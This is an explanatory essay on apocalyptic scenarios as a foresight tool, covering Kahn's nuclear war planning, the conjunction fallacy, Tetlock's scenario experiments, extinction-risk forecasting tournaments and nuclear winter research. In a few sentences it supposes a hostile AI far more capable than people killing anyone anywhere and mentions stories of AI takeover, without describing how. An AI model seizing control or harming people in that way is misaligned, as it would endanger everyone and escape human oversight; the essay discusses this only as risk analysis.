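# Apocalyptic scenarios as a method of foresight for catastrophic risks

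## What an apocalyptic scenario is and what it is used for

An apocalyptic scenario describes, as a sequence of events, how civilisation could collapse or humanity could die out. A crisis begins, people make decisions, the damage spreads, and at the end few people or none remain. Analysts, campaigners and novelists have written such scenarios about nuclear war, famine, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these writers want readers to judge a danger while there is still time to act on it. People disagree about whether stories about the end of the world are a sound way to do that, partly because they use the same terms for different things.

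In planning, a scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. For example, two nuclear powers clash over a border, a radar operator mistakes a fault for an attack, and his commanders launch. A forecast gives a probability or date for a defined event, such as a 2% chance that a nuclear weapon kills someone before 2030. Anyone can score that forecast in 2030 by checking what happened, but not the radar scenario, because its writer claimed only that it could happen. Scenarios are part of foresight, a family of methods that lay out several plausible futures so that people can prepare for them.

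Two more terms concern the size of the disaster. A global catastrophe kills or ruins a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. One may have happened about 70,000 years ago, when the human population perhaps fell to between three and ten thousand after a supervolcano erupted. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give this example in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* and add that researchers still dispute the timing and depth of the fall and the volcano's part in it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as the risk from an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. The two terms differ in whether humanity could recover, so anyone who claims that an event would end humanity has to explain both the destruction and why any survivors would fail to rebuild.

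### Herman Kahn's war scenarios

The scenario became a planning tool in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where the analyst Herman Kahn wrote out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, credits Kahn with convincing the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, only some of which it would want. Kahn attached no probabilities to his scenarios because he meant them as possibilities to plan with.

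Kahn's scenarios were mostly not apocalyptic in the sense given above. *How Many Can Be Saved* (Kahn, 1959) argued that all-out thermonuclear war would be a limited catastrophe, though unprecedented in some ways, at a time when many people believed it meant mutual annihilation. Kahn wanted readers to tell one disaster from another. One of his tables, titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", started at two million dead (*Nuclear Philosopher*, Washington Examiner).

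The grades mattered because they gave planners something to do. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) covered shelters, fallout and economic recovery, on the grounds that non-military defense might let the United States survive as a nation and might also increase its freedom of action. The second aim is a reason for some caution, since an institution that wants freedom of action in a nuclear crisis has an interest in finding nuclear war survivable. The evidence for recovery came largely from history. Kahn pointed to the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War. It rebuilt in six years, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), an account compiled from Kahn's books. Hirshleifer's *Economic Recovery* (1965) likewise found no historical grounds for pessimism about ultimate recovery. But no country in that record had lost most of its cities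 in a day. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* also casts doubt on estimates of this kind, because the computer models assumed that people would react as planned.

After leaving RAND and co-founding the Hudson Institute, Kahn made the general case for the method with Anthony Wiener in a 1967 book, in a passage now available as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They argued that real examples of the events that worry planners are scarce, and that invented case histories can partly fill the gap. They added that writing a scenario forces analysts to work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion, such as how a political quarrel affects a military decision. They conceded that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out.

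Critics objected that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they mislead. Kahn and Wiener answered that a scenario is not a prediction, and that history is full of events that most observers would have called implausible beforehand. This is fair, but events can't prove a scenario wrong if it predicts nothing, so readers need some other test, such as whether each step follows from the last and whether the mechanism behind it exists. Planners at General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell, who adopted the method in the 1970s, made such a test harder to apply. Millett writes that they described alternative end states regardless of the steps that led there.

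### Foresight, agitation and fiction

Planning is only one reason to describe a catastrophe. In *Climate catastrophe*, a 2023 article on imagining the worst outcomes of global warming, Davidson and Kemp distinguish three uses for such descriptions, and the distinction applies easily to other dangers.

| Use | Makers | Audience | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Scientists, economists, philosophers | Policymakers, politicians, businesses, activists | To assess how likely the worst outcomes are and inform the response |
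| Agitation | Activists and other political actors | The public, governments, other activists | To get people to act |
| Fiction | Writers and film-makers | The broader public | To imagine and explore a world in which the catastrophe has happened |

Davidson and Kemp count numerical forecasts as part of foresight, along with scenarios and war games. They judge each use of apocalyptic scenarios by its own standard. Foresight goes wrong when analysts simplify so much that they leave out how societies would respond. Campaigners may exaggerate the evidence, or write as though all of humanity had the same interests and faced the same choice. Novelists have no duty to be accurate, but the ruined worlds they describe can become a spectacle that readers enjoy and forget.

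Apocalyptic scenarios written as fiction, advocacy and analysis can overlap. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), a heatwave kills millions in India and leads to eco-terrorism, experiments in cooling the planet and new United Nations bodies. Davidson and Kemp liken the novel to the best scenario exercises, though such exercises often omit these chains of response. The overlap can also confuse readers. A campaigner may choose the worst case because it moves people, and a reader who mistakes it for an analyst's estimate will misjudge how likely it is.

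Davidson and Kemp also object to critics who call every account of disaster doomism. They reserve that word for people who treat catastrophe as near and unavoidable, as opposed to risk realists, who treat it as one possible future that people can still prevent. Both may describe the same collapse, but doomists prepare for life after it while risk realists look for ways to stop it. The political theorist Mathias Thaler, whom Davidson and Kemp cite, credits pessimists with countering false optimism. But claiming certainty goes beyond the evidence and may discredit people who give more careful warnings. As a compromise, Davidson and Kemp suggest that pessimists openly reason *as if* collapse were certain while admitting that it is not. They add that even careful warnings can be dangerous, since governments can use talk of emergency to justify repressive powers.

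### Why the hazard is only part of the disaster

A writer can avoid doomism and still misdescribe how people die. Disaster researchers break disasters into parts, which Nathaniel Cooke illustrates with an imaginary earthquake in an introduction to their work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The hazard is the earthquake. Exposure is who and what is in its way, in this case a village in an earthquake zone. Vulnerability is how easily they are harmed, which is greater here because the houses are badly built and there is no warning system. The response is what people do about the disaster, here a relief operation, which can make matters worse if it is clumsy. The villagers also have some resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and recover, because they have lived through disasters before and own useful tools. If the only granary collapses, people who survived the earthquake may die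 of hunger.

Suppose a story about a disaster describes only the hazard: a great earthquake struck, and a village died. The reader learns how big the earthquake was, but not who died, why, or what would have saved them. Sturdier houses, a siren or a second granary would each have reduced the death toll, but the story leaves them out, so the only remedy it suggests is to stop the earthquake, which nobody can do.

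A nuclear war scenario that stops at the explosions also leaves out who survives and how the economy recovers. In *The Postattack Population of the United States*, Lowry (1966) simulated five attacks, varied the assumptions about damage to get fifteen outcomes, and found deaths ranging from 2 to 62 percent of the population. He also calculated the age, sex and colour of the survivors, who would not be a cross-section of the country. People in rural areas would be more likely to survive than people in cities and suburbs, according to the Atomic Archive report, and economic recovery would depend partly on whether the survivors could organise themselves.

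Cooke complains that people who study human extinction often picture a single hazard striking humanity as if everyone were alike. One objection is that asking who is exposed seems pointless if a hazard, such as a hostile AI far more capable than people, could kill anyone anywhere. Cooke replies that nobody was exposed until somebody built the AI, so the useful questions are which steps led there and at which of them people could have stopped. This is a good answer for a technology, and it shifts the scenario's focus to people's decisions. There may also be no single hazard to describe. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite work by Liu, Lauta and Maas on "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation ends through slow, interconnected failures without any single dramatic event.

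### The argument for studying unlikely disasters

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends spending effort on events that will probably never happen. He cites a rule of risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He borrows an illustration from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is considered the worse mistake. In both places, the standard of proof depends on how harmful a mistake would be. With extinction, the more harmful mistake is to set aside a danger that turns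 out to be real.

A simple calculation puts the rule into numbers. Multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill, and the result is the expected number of deaths. For an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive:

- at a probability of 1 in 1,000, expected deaths are 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 million;
- at a probability of 1 in 100,000, they are 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000.

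The figure of 80,000 deaths is an average that weighs two outcomes by their chances: either the event happens and everyone dies, or it does not and no one does. Any government would take an accident seriously if it were sure to kill 80,000 people, and on this reckoning it should take a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction seriously too. Price suggests a lower rate, that of serious accidents in commercial aviation, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that threatened the species. That rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. With 8 billion lives at stake, even a risk of one in 10 million amounts to 800 expected deaths.

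The multiplication is sound, but the probability used in it is a guess. Nobody has measured the chance that a new technology will cause human extinction, and there are no past human extinctions to estimate it from. Davidson and Kemp note that forecasters' accuracy falls off beyond about a year, and that nobody knows whether they can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.0001%. For 8 billion people, that is the difference between 8 million expected deaths and 8,000. The two figures in Price's own main example also differ by a factor of 1,000. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about 1 in 100, even though both groups could inspect the shuttle and it had already flown.

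Price anticipates the difficulty. He replies that engineers had no large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and that people who must choose have to work with rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of vast harm count, then anyone who invents a vast enough harm can demand that everyone else give way. Price admits that this is a reasonable point, but he responds by relying on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

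Both replies make the argument depend on the quality of the experts rather than the size of the catastrophe, and Price acknowledges that major figures in AI stand on both sides. His rule shows that a danger deserves study and that a confident dismissal needs good evidence, but it cannot show how much to spend on one danger rather than another, because that requires the guessed probability to be roughly right. A scenario may help here if its writer sets out the steps, because a critic can then say which one looks wrong, which is not possible with a probability alone.

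### From warning to action

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. In a well-known model that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, a fear appeal works only if people believe that the threat is serious and could reach them, and also that some action works and they are able to take it. The second belief is called efficacy. People who see no threat ignore the message, while those who see a threat and a workable action tend to act. Those who see a threat but no way out tend to deal with their fear instead of the danger, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or giving up. If the model is right, a doomist scenario should fail as a warning however accurate it is, because it describes a threat that no action can prevent. Davidson and Kemp also expect a message that calamity is inevitable to be far more likely to produce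 fatalism than one that leaves room to act, although they find no good evidence that frightening messages backfire in general.

Whether a scenario served its purpose therefore depends on the answers to three questions, which apply equally to a film about nuclear war, a warning of famine and a story of AI takeover that gives dates for its events.

To judge what a forecast got right or wrong, readers can compare its stated dates and numbers with what happened. If a scenario made no prediction, they can instead check whether its mechanism was real and whether events followed any of the branches its writer described.

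An apocalyptic scenario may describe the hazard correctly but get the death toll badly wrong because its writer overlooked who was most vulnerable or how people would adapt.

Another question is how the scenario's audience responded. Readers may have prepared, pressed their governments to act, lost hope or carried on as before. This is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because people who heed a warning can prevent the disaster that would have proved it right.

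## Do detailed scenarios improve judgements of probability?

A scenario that sets out its steps gives critics something to check, but the same detail can make it too easy to believe. Each added event makes the whole story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, yet many readers find the fuller story more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) measured this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and their subjects included professional forecasters.

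### When a story seems likelier than its ending

The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. An earthquake in California is one possible cause of a deadly flood in North America. A hurricane or a failed dam could also cause one, so a deadly flood there must be at least as likely as the earthquake and flood together. People who judge the detailed story more probable than an event it includes commit the conjunction fallacy.

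In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia how likely several events were in the following year. Half the students considered "a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983" in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood with the same toll. That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

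| Event in 1983 | Detail added for the other group | Judges | Event alone | With the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | California earthquake causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

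The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who read only about the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman think that mentioning a cause encourages people to judge how likely a break would be if Russia did invade, which is an easier question. That probability is high, and it raises the estimate for the two events together, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

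Nobody in these experiments saw both versions, so no individual contradicted himself. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that this design has an advantage, because the forecasters who saw only the break in relations can't have taken it to mean a break without an invasion. The design is also closer to ordinary life, where an analyst usually reads one scenario without a shorter version to compare it with.

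The error also appears when people can compare the two versions directly. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. 85% of them judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman accept that some may have chosen the longer answer because it tells a listener more about Linda. But when another group was asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the longer one. Physicians made the error too. When 103 of them ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, about nine in ten of the direct comparisons contained it. For example, they ranked partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone.

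Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so these figures don't show how common it is elsewhere. They also found that the error rate depends heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When students first estimated how many men were over 55, the share making the error fell to 31%. When they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 25%, and with both changes it was 11%. Someone presenting an apocalyptic scenario could use both methods by asking readers to estimate the final outcome and each main event separately, as numbers of futures out of 1,000, before they judge the whole story. This might help less with a unique event than with a group of men, whom readers can imagine counting.

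### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Scenario consultants often recommend their method for reducing overconfidence, arguing that a manager who has imagined several futures will be less sure of the one she expects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Econlib (2006), the experts worked through ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. In one Canadian scenario, Quebec seceded, the Maritime provinces stayed close to Ontario, and Alberta considered joining the United States.

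If a set of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must sum to 100%. The experts' probabilities summed to roughly 100% before the exercise, but afterwards those for Canada summed to 158% on average. An expert who gives three outcomes 70%, 50% and 38% can divide each by 1.58 to get 44%, 32% and 24%, which sum to 100%. However, the outcome she pictured most vividly may still have too large a share.

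Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes usually forecast better, but in the scenario exercises they made larger errors than hedgehogs, and foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the scenarios' effect grew with the amount of detail and was stronger for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same. Apocalyptic scenarios are detailed stories of extreme change, and their usual audience includes open-minded specialists.

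The two groups also responded differently when Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities added up to an impossible total. Hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had arrived at during it. Some of the distortion could therefore remain in the foxes' corrected estimates.

It is less clear that the exercises made forecasts worse. Econlib reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, while LeCompte describes the evidence for a loss of accuracy as limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to make forecasts less accurate. The same exercise might have improved forecasts about a country that did break up. The sum of 158% is better evidence of a problem, because it is wrong whatever happened to Canada.

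Hedgehogs avoided much of this error by dismissing strange possibilities, but the same habit may make them slow to accept a correct warning. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics who had strong theories and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that historical events had nearly gone another way.

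Training might help forecasters do better than either group. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module on common errors of judgement during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The questions were geopolitical, and researchers could score them before a tournament ended, so the finding can't show that training would improve forecasts of human extinction.

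### Long stories and multiple routes

Two calculations show why it is so easy to misjudge a catastrophe from a story about it. Suppose that a scenario has seven steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

A scenario with seven steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about a 21% chance of coming true, so it will probably not happen even though every step is likely. The result is very sensitive to the figure for each step. A critic who puts each step at 60% gets about 3%.

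Critics can also misuse this calculation. Each figure has to be the chance of a step *given the steps before it*, and the sixth stage of a crisis may be almost certain once the first five have happened. A critic who ignores this, or who splits one step into four and gives each a modest probability, can make almost any story look impossible.

Suppose a disaster could happen in ten independent ways, each with only a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 18%.

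If a critic then proves that one of the ten routes is impossible, the chance of disaster falls only from 18% to 17%. To dismiss the danger, the critic would need an argument against all the routes, perhaps that they share an impossible step. For the same reason, the scenario's author can't treat good reasons to fear the disaster as good reasons to believe this particular account of it.

Tversky and Kahneman expect people to misjudge the probability of two kinds of outcome: those that follow from a chain of likely steps and those that can come about in many unlikely ways. They write that scenarios make the first kind seem more probable than the second, even when the two are equally probable. A careful plan seems likely to succeed because each stage seems likely to work and each of its many possible failures is improbable.

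The figure of 18% depends on two assumptions. One is that the routes are independent. If all ten depended on the same failure, so that they happened together or not at all, the chance of disaster would be only 2%. The other is that 2% is right for each route. Imagining the routes in detail could have inflated the estimates, as it did for Tetlock's experts. If it had raised each one from 0.5% to 2%, the true chance of disaster from ten independent routes would be about 5%.

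### What scenarios can do without a probability

These errors count against using scenarios to estimate probabilities, but scenarios have other uses. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. Such bounds follow from the rule that their subjects broke. If analysts have good reason to give a complete story a 1% chance, its outcome has at least a 1% chance, because other stories may also lead to it.

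Working through a scenario can reveal some routes to a catastrophe that are missing from a list of the known ones. It can also test a plan. Suppose a hospital keeps its emergency generators in the basement. The staff work through a flood scenario and realise that the water that cuts off the mains supply would also submerge the generators. They can see this fault without knowing whether the chance of a flood is 1% or 3%, and moving the generators may be worthwhile at either figure.

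Scenarios also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose one analyst gives a disaster a 21% chance and another gives it 2%. They go through its seven steps and find that they both give each of the first six an 80% chance, but the first analyst gives the last step 80% and the second gives it 8%. They can now argue about that one step, and perhaps look for evidence on it.

These are arguments for scenarios, but there is much less evidence that they work in practice. Davidson and Kemp, citing a 2023 review by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, report that scenario planning has many schools but that few people have tested how effective each one is. Many published accounts also lack the detail a reviewer would need to compare them. Testing is difficult partly because a company that used scenarios and then did well might have done well anyway, so a fair test needs similar organisations that did not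 use them. With so few tests, it is unclear whether scenario planning works, and buyers have reason to be wary of consultants who promise better forecasts.

Davidson and Kemp find the same weakness in most methods of collecting expert opinion. They make an exception for some versions of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, learn what the others think and then revise their own. There is some evidence that one version is accurate in forecasting tournaments and in near-term searches for emerging problems.

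### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score participants' forecasts, are an alternative to scenarios. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in such tournaments, to forecast human extinction and try to persuade one another. Davidson and Kemp report that superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%. For a population of 8 billion, these figures correspond to 80 million and 480 million expected deaths.

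Argument did not bring the groups together, perhaps partly because no result before 2100 could settle the question, whereas people who are wrong in an ordinary tournament soon find out. Each side could also find reasons to discount the other without establishing which estimate was right. By LeCompte's account, Tetlock had found that experts overestimate rare events even more than well-informed outsiders do, and people may choose to study extinction because they already think it likely. The experts could reply that forecasting habits learned on elections and border disputes are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology.

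Another exercise suggests that even the lower figure needs care. Davidson and Kemp report that in 2022 the Good Judgment Project, which runs forecasting teams, asked superforecasters how likely climate change was to be a cause of human extinction by 2100, and they estimated around 1%. If climate change alone accounts for 1%, then a total risk of 1% leaves almost nothing for war, pandemics, AI and everything else. The two exercises were separate and the figures are rounded, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the mismatch resembles the flood experiment, in which one group judged an event and another judged one of its causes, and nobody had to reconcile the answers. When forecasters give "1%" for dangers this remote, they may mean little more than "very unlikely".

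### What a good record can show about 2100

A superforecaster's record is evidence of skill. LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's study, the people who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones. But a forecaster can be better than others and still be wrong about a particular estimate, and a study that lasted about twenty years could not test forecasts for the end of the century.

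The low probabilities make the problem worse. If the risk were the same every year from 2022 to 2100, the experts' total of 6% would mean a chance of about 1 in 1,300 each year, and the superforecasters' total of 1% would mean about 1 in 7,800. Both groups would expect no extinction in the next ten years. Extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts, and even survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts 94%, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then favour the superforecasters' estimate by odds of only 99 to 94.

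Forecasters can be scored on short-term questions, such as how well an AI will do on a given test by a given date. A group that expected progress to be slower or faster than it was should reconsider when dangerous systems might arrive. But the probability they give for extinction also depends on what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a forecaster who predicts test results accurately could still be badly wrong about both.

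Davidson and Kemp wrote in 2023 that there was no strong evidence that forecasters beat random guessing over periods such as decades. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since reported more mixed results. It examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise had not helped with the shorter forecasts.

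Expertise can therefore help over decades, on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out by then. For people who forecast catastrophes, this means that an advantage measured in the absence of a catastrophe may not hold if one occurs.

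Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on bets that would put their reputations at stake. In a dispute about extinction risk, the two sides would identify possible events in the next few years on which they disagree, and each would state how far it would change its mind if an event did or did not happen. Scenarios could supply some of those events. If a story that ends in 2100 gives dates for its early steps, people can check those steps long before then.

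## Nuclear winter and The Day After, 1983

Nuclear winter is the period of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. In 1983, five American scientists described it as a series of physical steps. Scientists can test several of these steps separately, but they can't test the whole series without a nuclear war. That November, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding towns. The model and the film reached the public within weeks of each other, and some people credit such images with contributing to arms control.

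### From burning cities to failed harvests

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) published the model in *Nuclear winter*, a paper in *Science*. The five-person team included the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a popular magazine article also titled *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) explained that the team had already calculated the cooling that dust from volcanic eruptions should cause. The result was usually a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. The team then applied the method to nuclear war.

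Their main example was a war of 5,000 megatons, equal to 5 billion tons of TNT, in about 10,400 explosions. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained what would follow:

1. The explosions set fire to cities and suburbs.
2. The fires produce black smoke, and rising hot air carries it high into the atmosphere.
3. The smoke spreads and absorbs sunlight. Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere falls to a few percent of normal, so that many plants can barely keep alive.
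4. The land cools, with the worst cold far from the coasts.
5. Crops fail and survivors run out of food.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review, reports that in this example the land cooled to about −20°C a month after the war. It was still colder than normal when the calculation stopped at 300 days. Sagan noted that the eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet the following year brought such hard freezes that people called it "the year without a summer". He wrote that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States, where cities held about a week's food.

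Sagan's figures for the second step show how much depends on a few estimates:

- Inner cities: 12,000 square kilometres burn, with 100,000 tonnes of fuel on each, and 1.1% of it rises as smoke. That makes 13 million tonnes.
- Suburbs: 230,000 square kilometres burn, with 15,000 tonnes of fuel on each, and 3.6% of it rises as smoke. That makes 124 million tonnes.

The total is 137 million tonnes of smoke, and Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million. If only half as much of the suburban fuel became smoke, the total would fall to 75 million tonnes. Other fires would add to the smoke, and DeHaas gives a figure of 225 million tons for all of it. The main example therefore had some margin above the threshold, but a smaller war would have less.

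Yet Sagan was most struck by the result for a much smaller war. If 1,000 explosions set fire to the centres of 100 cities, the land could freeze for months. Their total yield would be 100 megatons, or 0.8% of the world's strategic arsenals. Sagan concluded that governments should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause such a catastrophe.

The model was one-dimensional, meaning that it simulated smoke moving up and down through a column of air but not spreading horizontally. Sagan acknowledged this and estimated that circulation might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30%. He left this correction out of the rest of his article to give a margin of safety. He also left out effects that could make the cold last longer, so not all the omissions favoured his conclusion. Still, readers who remembered only the headline figure had an estimate that Sagan himself thought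 was probably too high.

Sagan opened the article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. This is compatible with Price's rule, which concerns only whether a danger deserves study. Summaries of the model did not always meet Sagan's standard. Turco and colleagues warned in their abstract of a serious threat to human survivors, whereas NASA's catalogue entry for the paper says that humans may not survive.

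### Milder results and a failed forecast

Other scientists soon replaced the column of air with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984) found that temperatures in the middle of a continent could still drop well below freezing within days, in any season. Scouras and colleagues nevertheless count it among the studies that found less severe cooling than the 1983 paper.

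Two of the same scientists, Thompson and Schneider (1986), then challenged the apocalyptic reading in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. In their models, winds moved the smoke, rain removed some of it, and heat from the oceans warmed the land. The cold was milder and shorter, and people began to call it a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider gave the original global apocalypse "a vanishingly low level of probability". They did not conclude that people far from the war would be safe, because crops can fail at temperatures well above freezing.

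The original five reviewed the evidence in *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990). They restated their first result as an average land cooling of 10 to 25°C and gave a new figure of 10 to 20°C for the northern mid-latitudes in midsummer. They described the changes as relatively minor, but *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported them as a retreat.

The estimate changed little partly because several large corrections cancelled out. The scientists had found that cities held much less of some fuels, including timber, than they first assumed. But they now thought burning fuel produced five or six times as much soot, the part of smoke that absorbs most light, and that rain would immediately wash out less of it. Such corrections are a normal part of science, and the basic physics had held up in several international reviews. But the estimate would have changed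 a lot if the corrections had all gone in the same direction, so the early agreement between studies was weaker evidence than it looked.

In January 1991, before the Gulf War reached Kuwait, Sagan and Turco made a forecast that people could check within months. They warned that if Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke turned day into night around the Persian Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but little of it rose high enough to spread around the world, and it did not damage Asian harvests. Sagan later included the forecast in a published list of his mistakes.

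The fires were a poor model of a burning city, because hundreds of separate wells do not heat the air as a single huge fire would, so they did not refute nuclear winter. They did show that two leading nuclear winter researchers had been too confident about how high smoke would rise, and scientists still disagree about this.

### How high the smoke would rise

Rain and other processes remove smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can stay there for years.

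After 2007 researchers turned to smaller wars, mainly between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues compare three studies of such a war:

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | The world cools by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after five years |
| Reisner and colleagues, Los Alamos National Laboratory | Modest effects in the first few years, and no nuclear winter in any simulation |
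| Wagman and colleagues, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | More cooling than Reisner found, but for less time than Mills found |

Mills and Reisner simulated the same war with the same climate model. They disagreed about how much fuel the cities contain and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in wind from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. Several of Mills's co-authors replied that Reisner had modelled a fire unlike those in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city.

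Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from policies that the idea of nuclear winter would undermine. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how smoke behaves, and many university scientists also have views on nuclear policy. The Livermore result doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it lies between the other two.

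The US Congress requested an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report reviews existing research but includes no new modelling, so it gives no new estimate of the cooling. It proposes four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Each assumes that countries fire only about half their stockpiles, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would fire everything. According to the report, the wars plausible today are far smaller than those in the 1980s studies.

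The committee was fairly confident about how the climate would respond to a given amount of smoke, but much less confident about the fires that produce it and the human decisions before and after them, from the choice of targets to the sharing of food. These uncertainties accumulate from step to step. The committee recommended that different teams simulate the same wars with their models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the committee also urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

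The first scenario identified a real mechanism. Scientists broadly agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a given war would put that much there. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

### Who would go hungry

All four of the committee's war scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere. Countries near the targets would suffer most from the explosions, and land in the middle of continents would cool more than coasts and islands. But people elsewhere could starve when grain exports stopped, even if their own climate hardly changed. Sagan pointed out that Japan imported 75% of its food and that many people in the tropics already had barely enough to eat. He thought Argentina, Australia and South Africa might escape the collapse of farming at first, if the smoke had little effect on the Southern Hemisphere.

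The 1983 scenario therefore did describe unequal harm. It said much less about what survivors might do to feed themselves.

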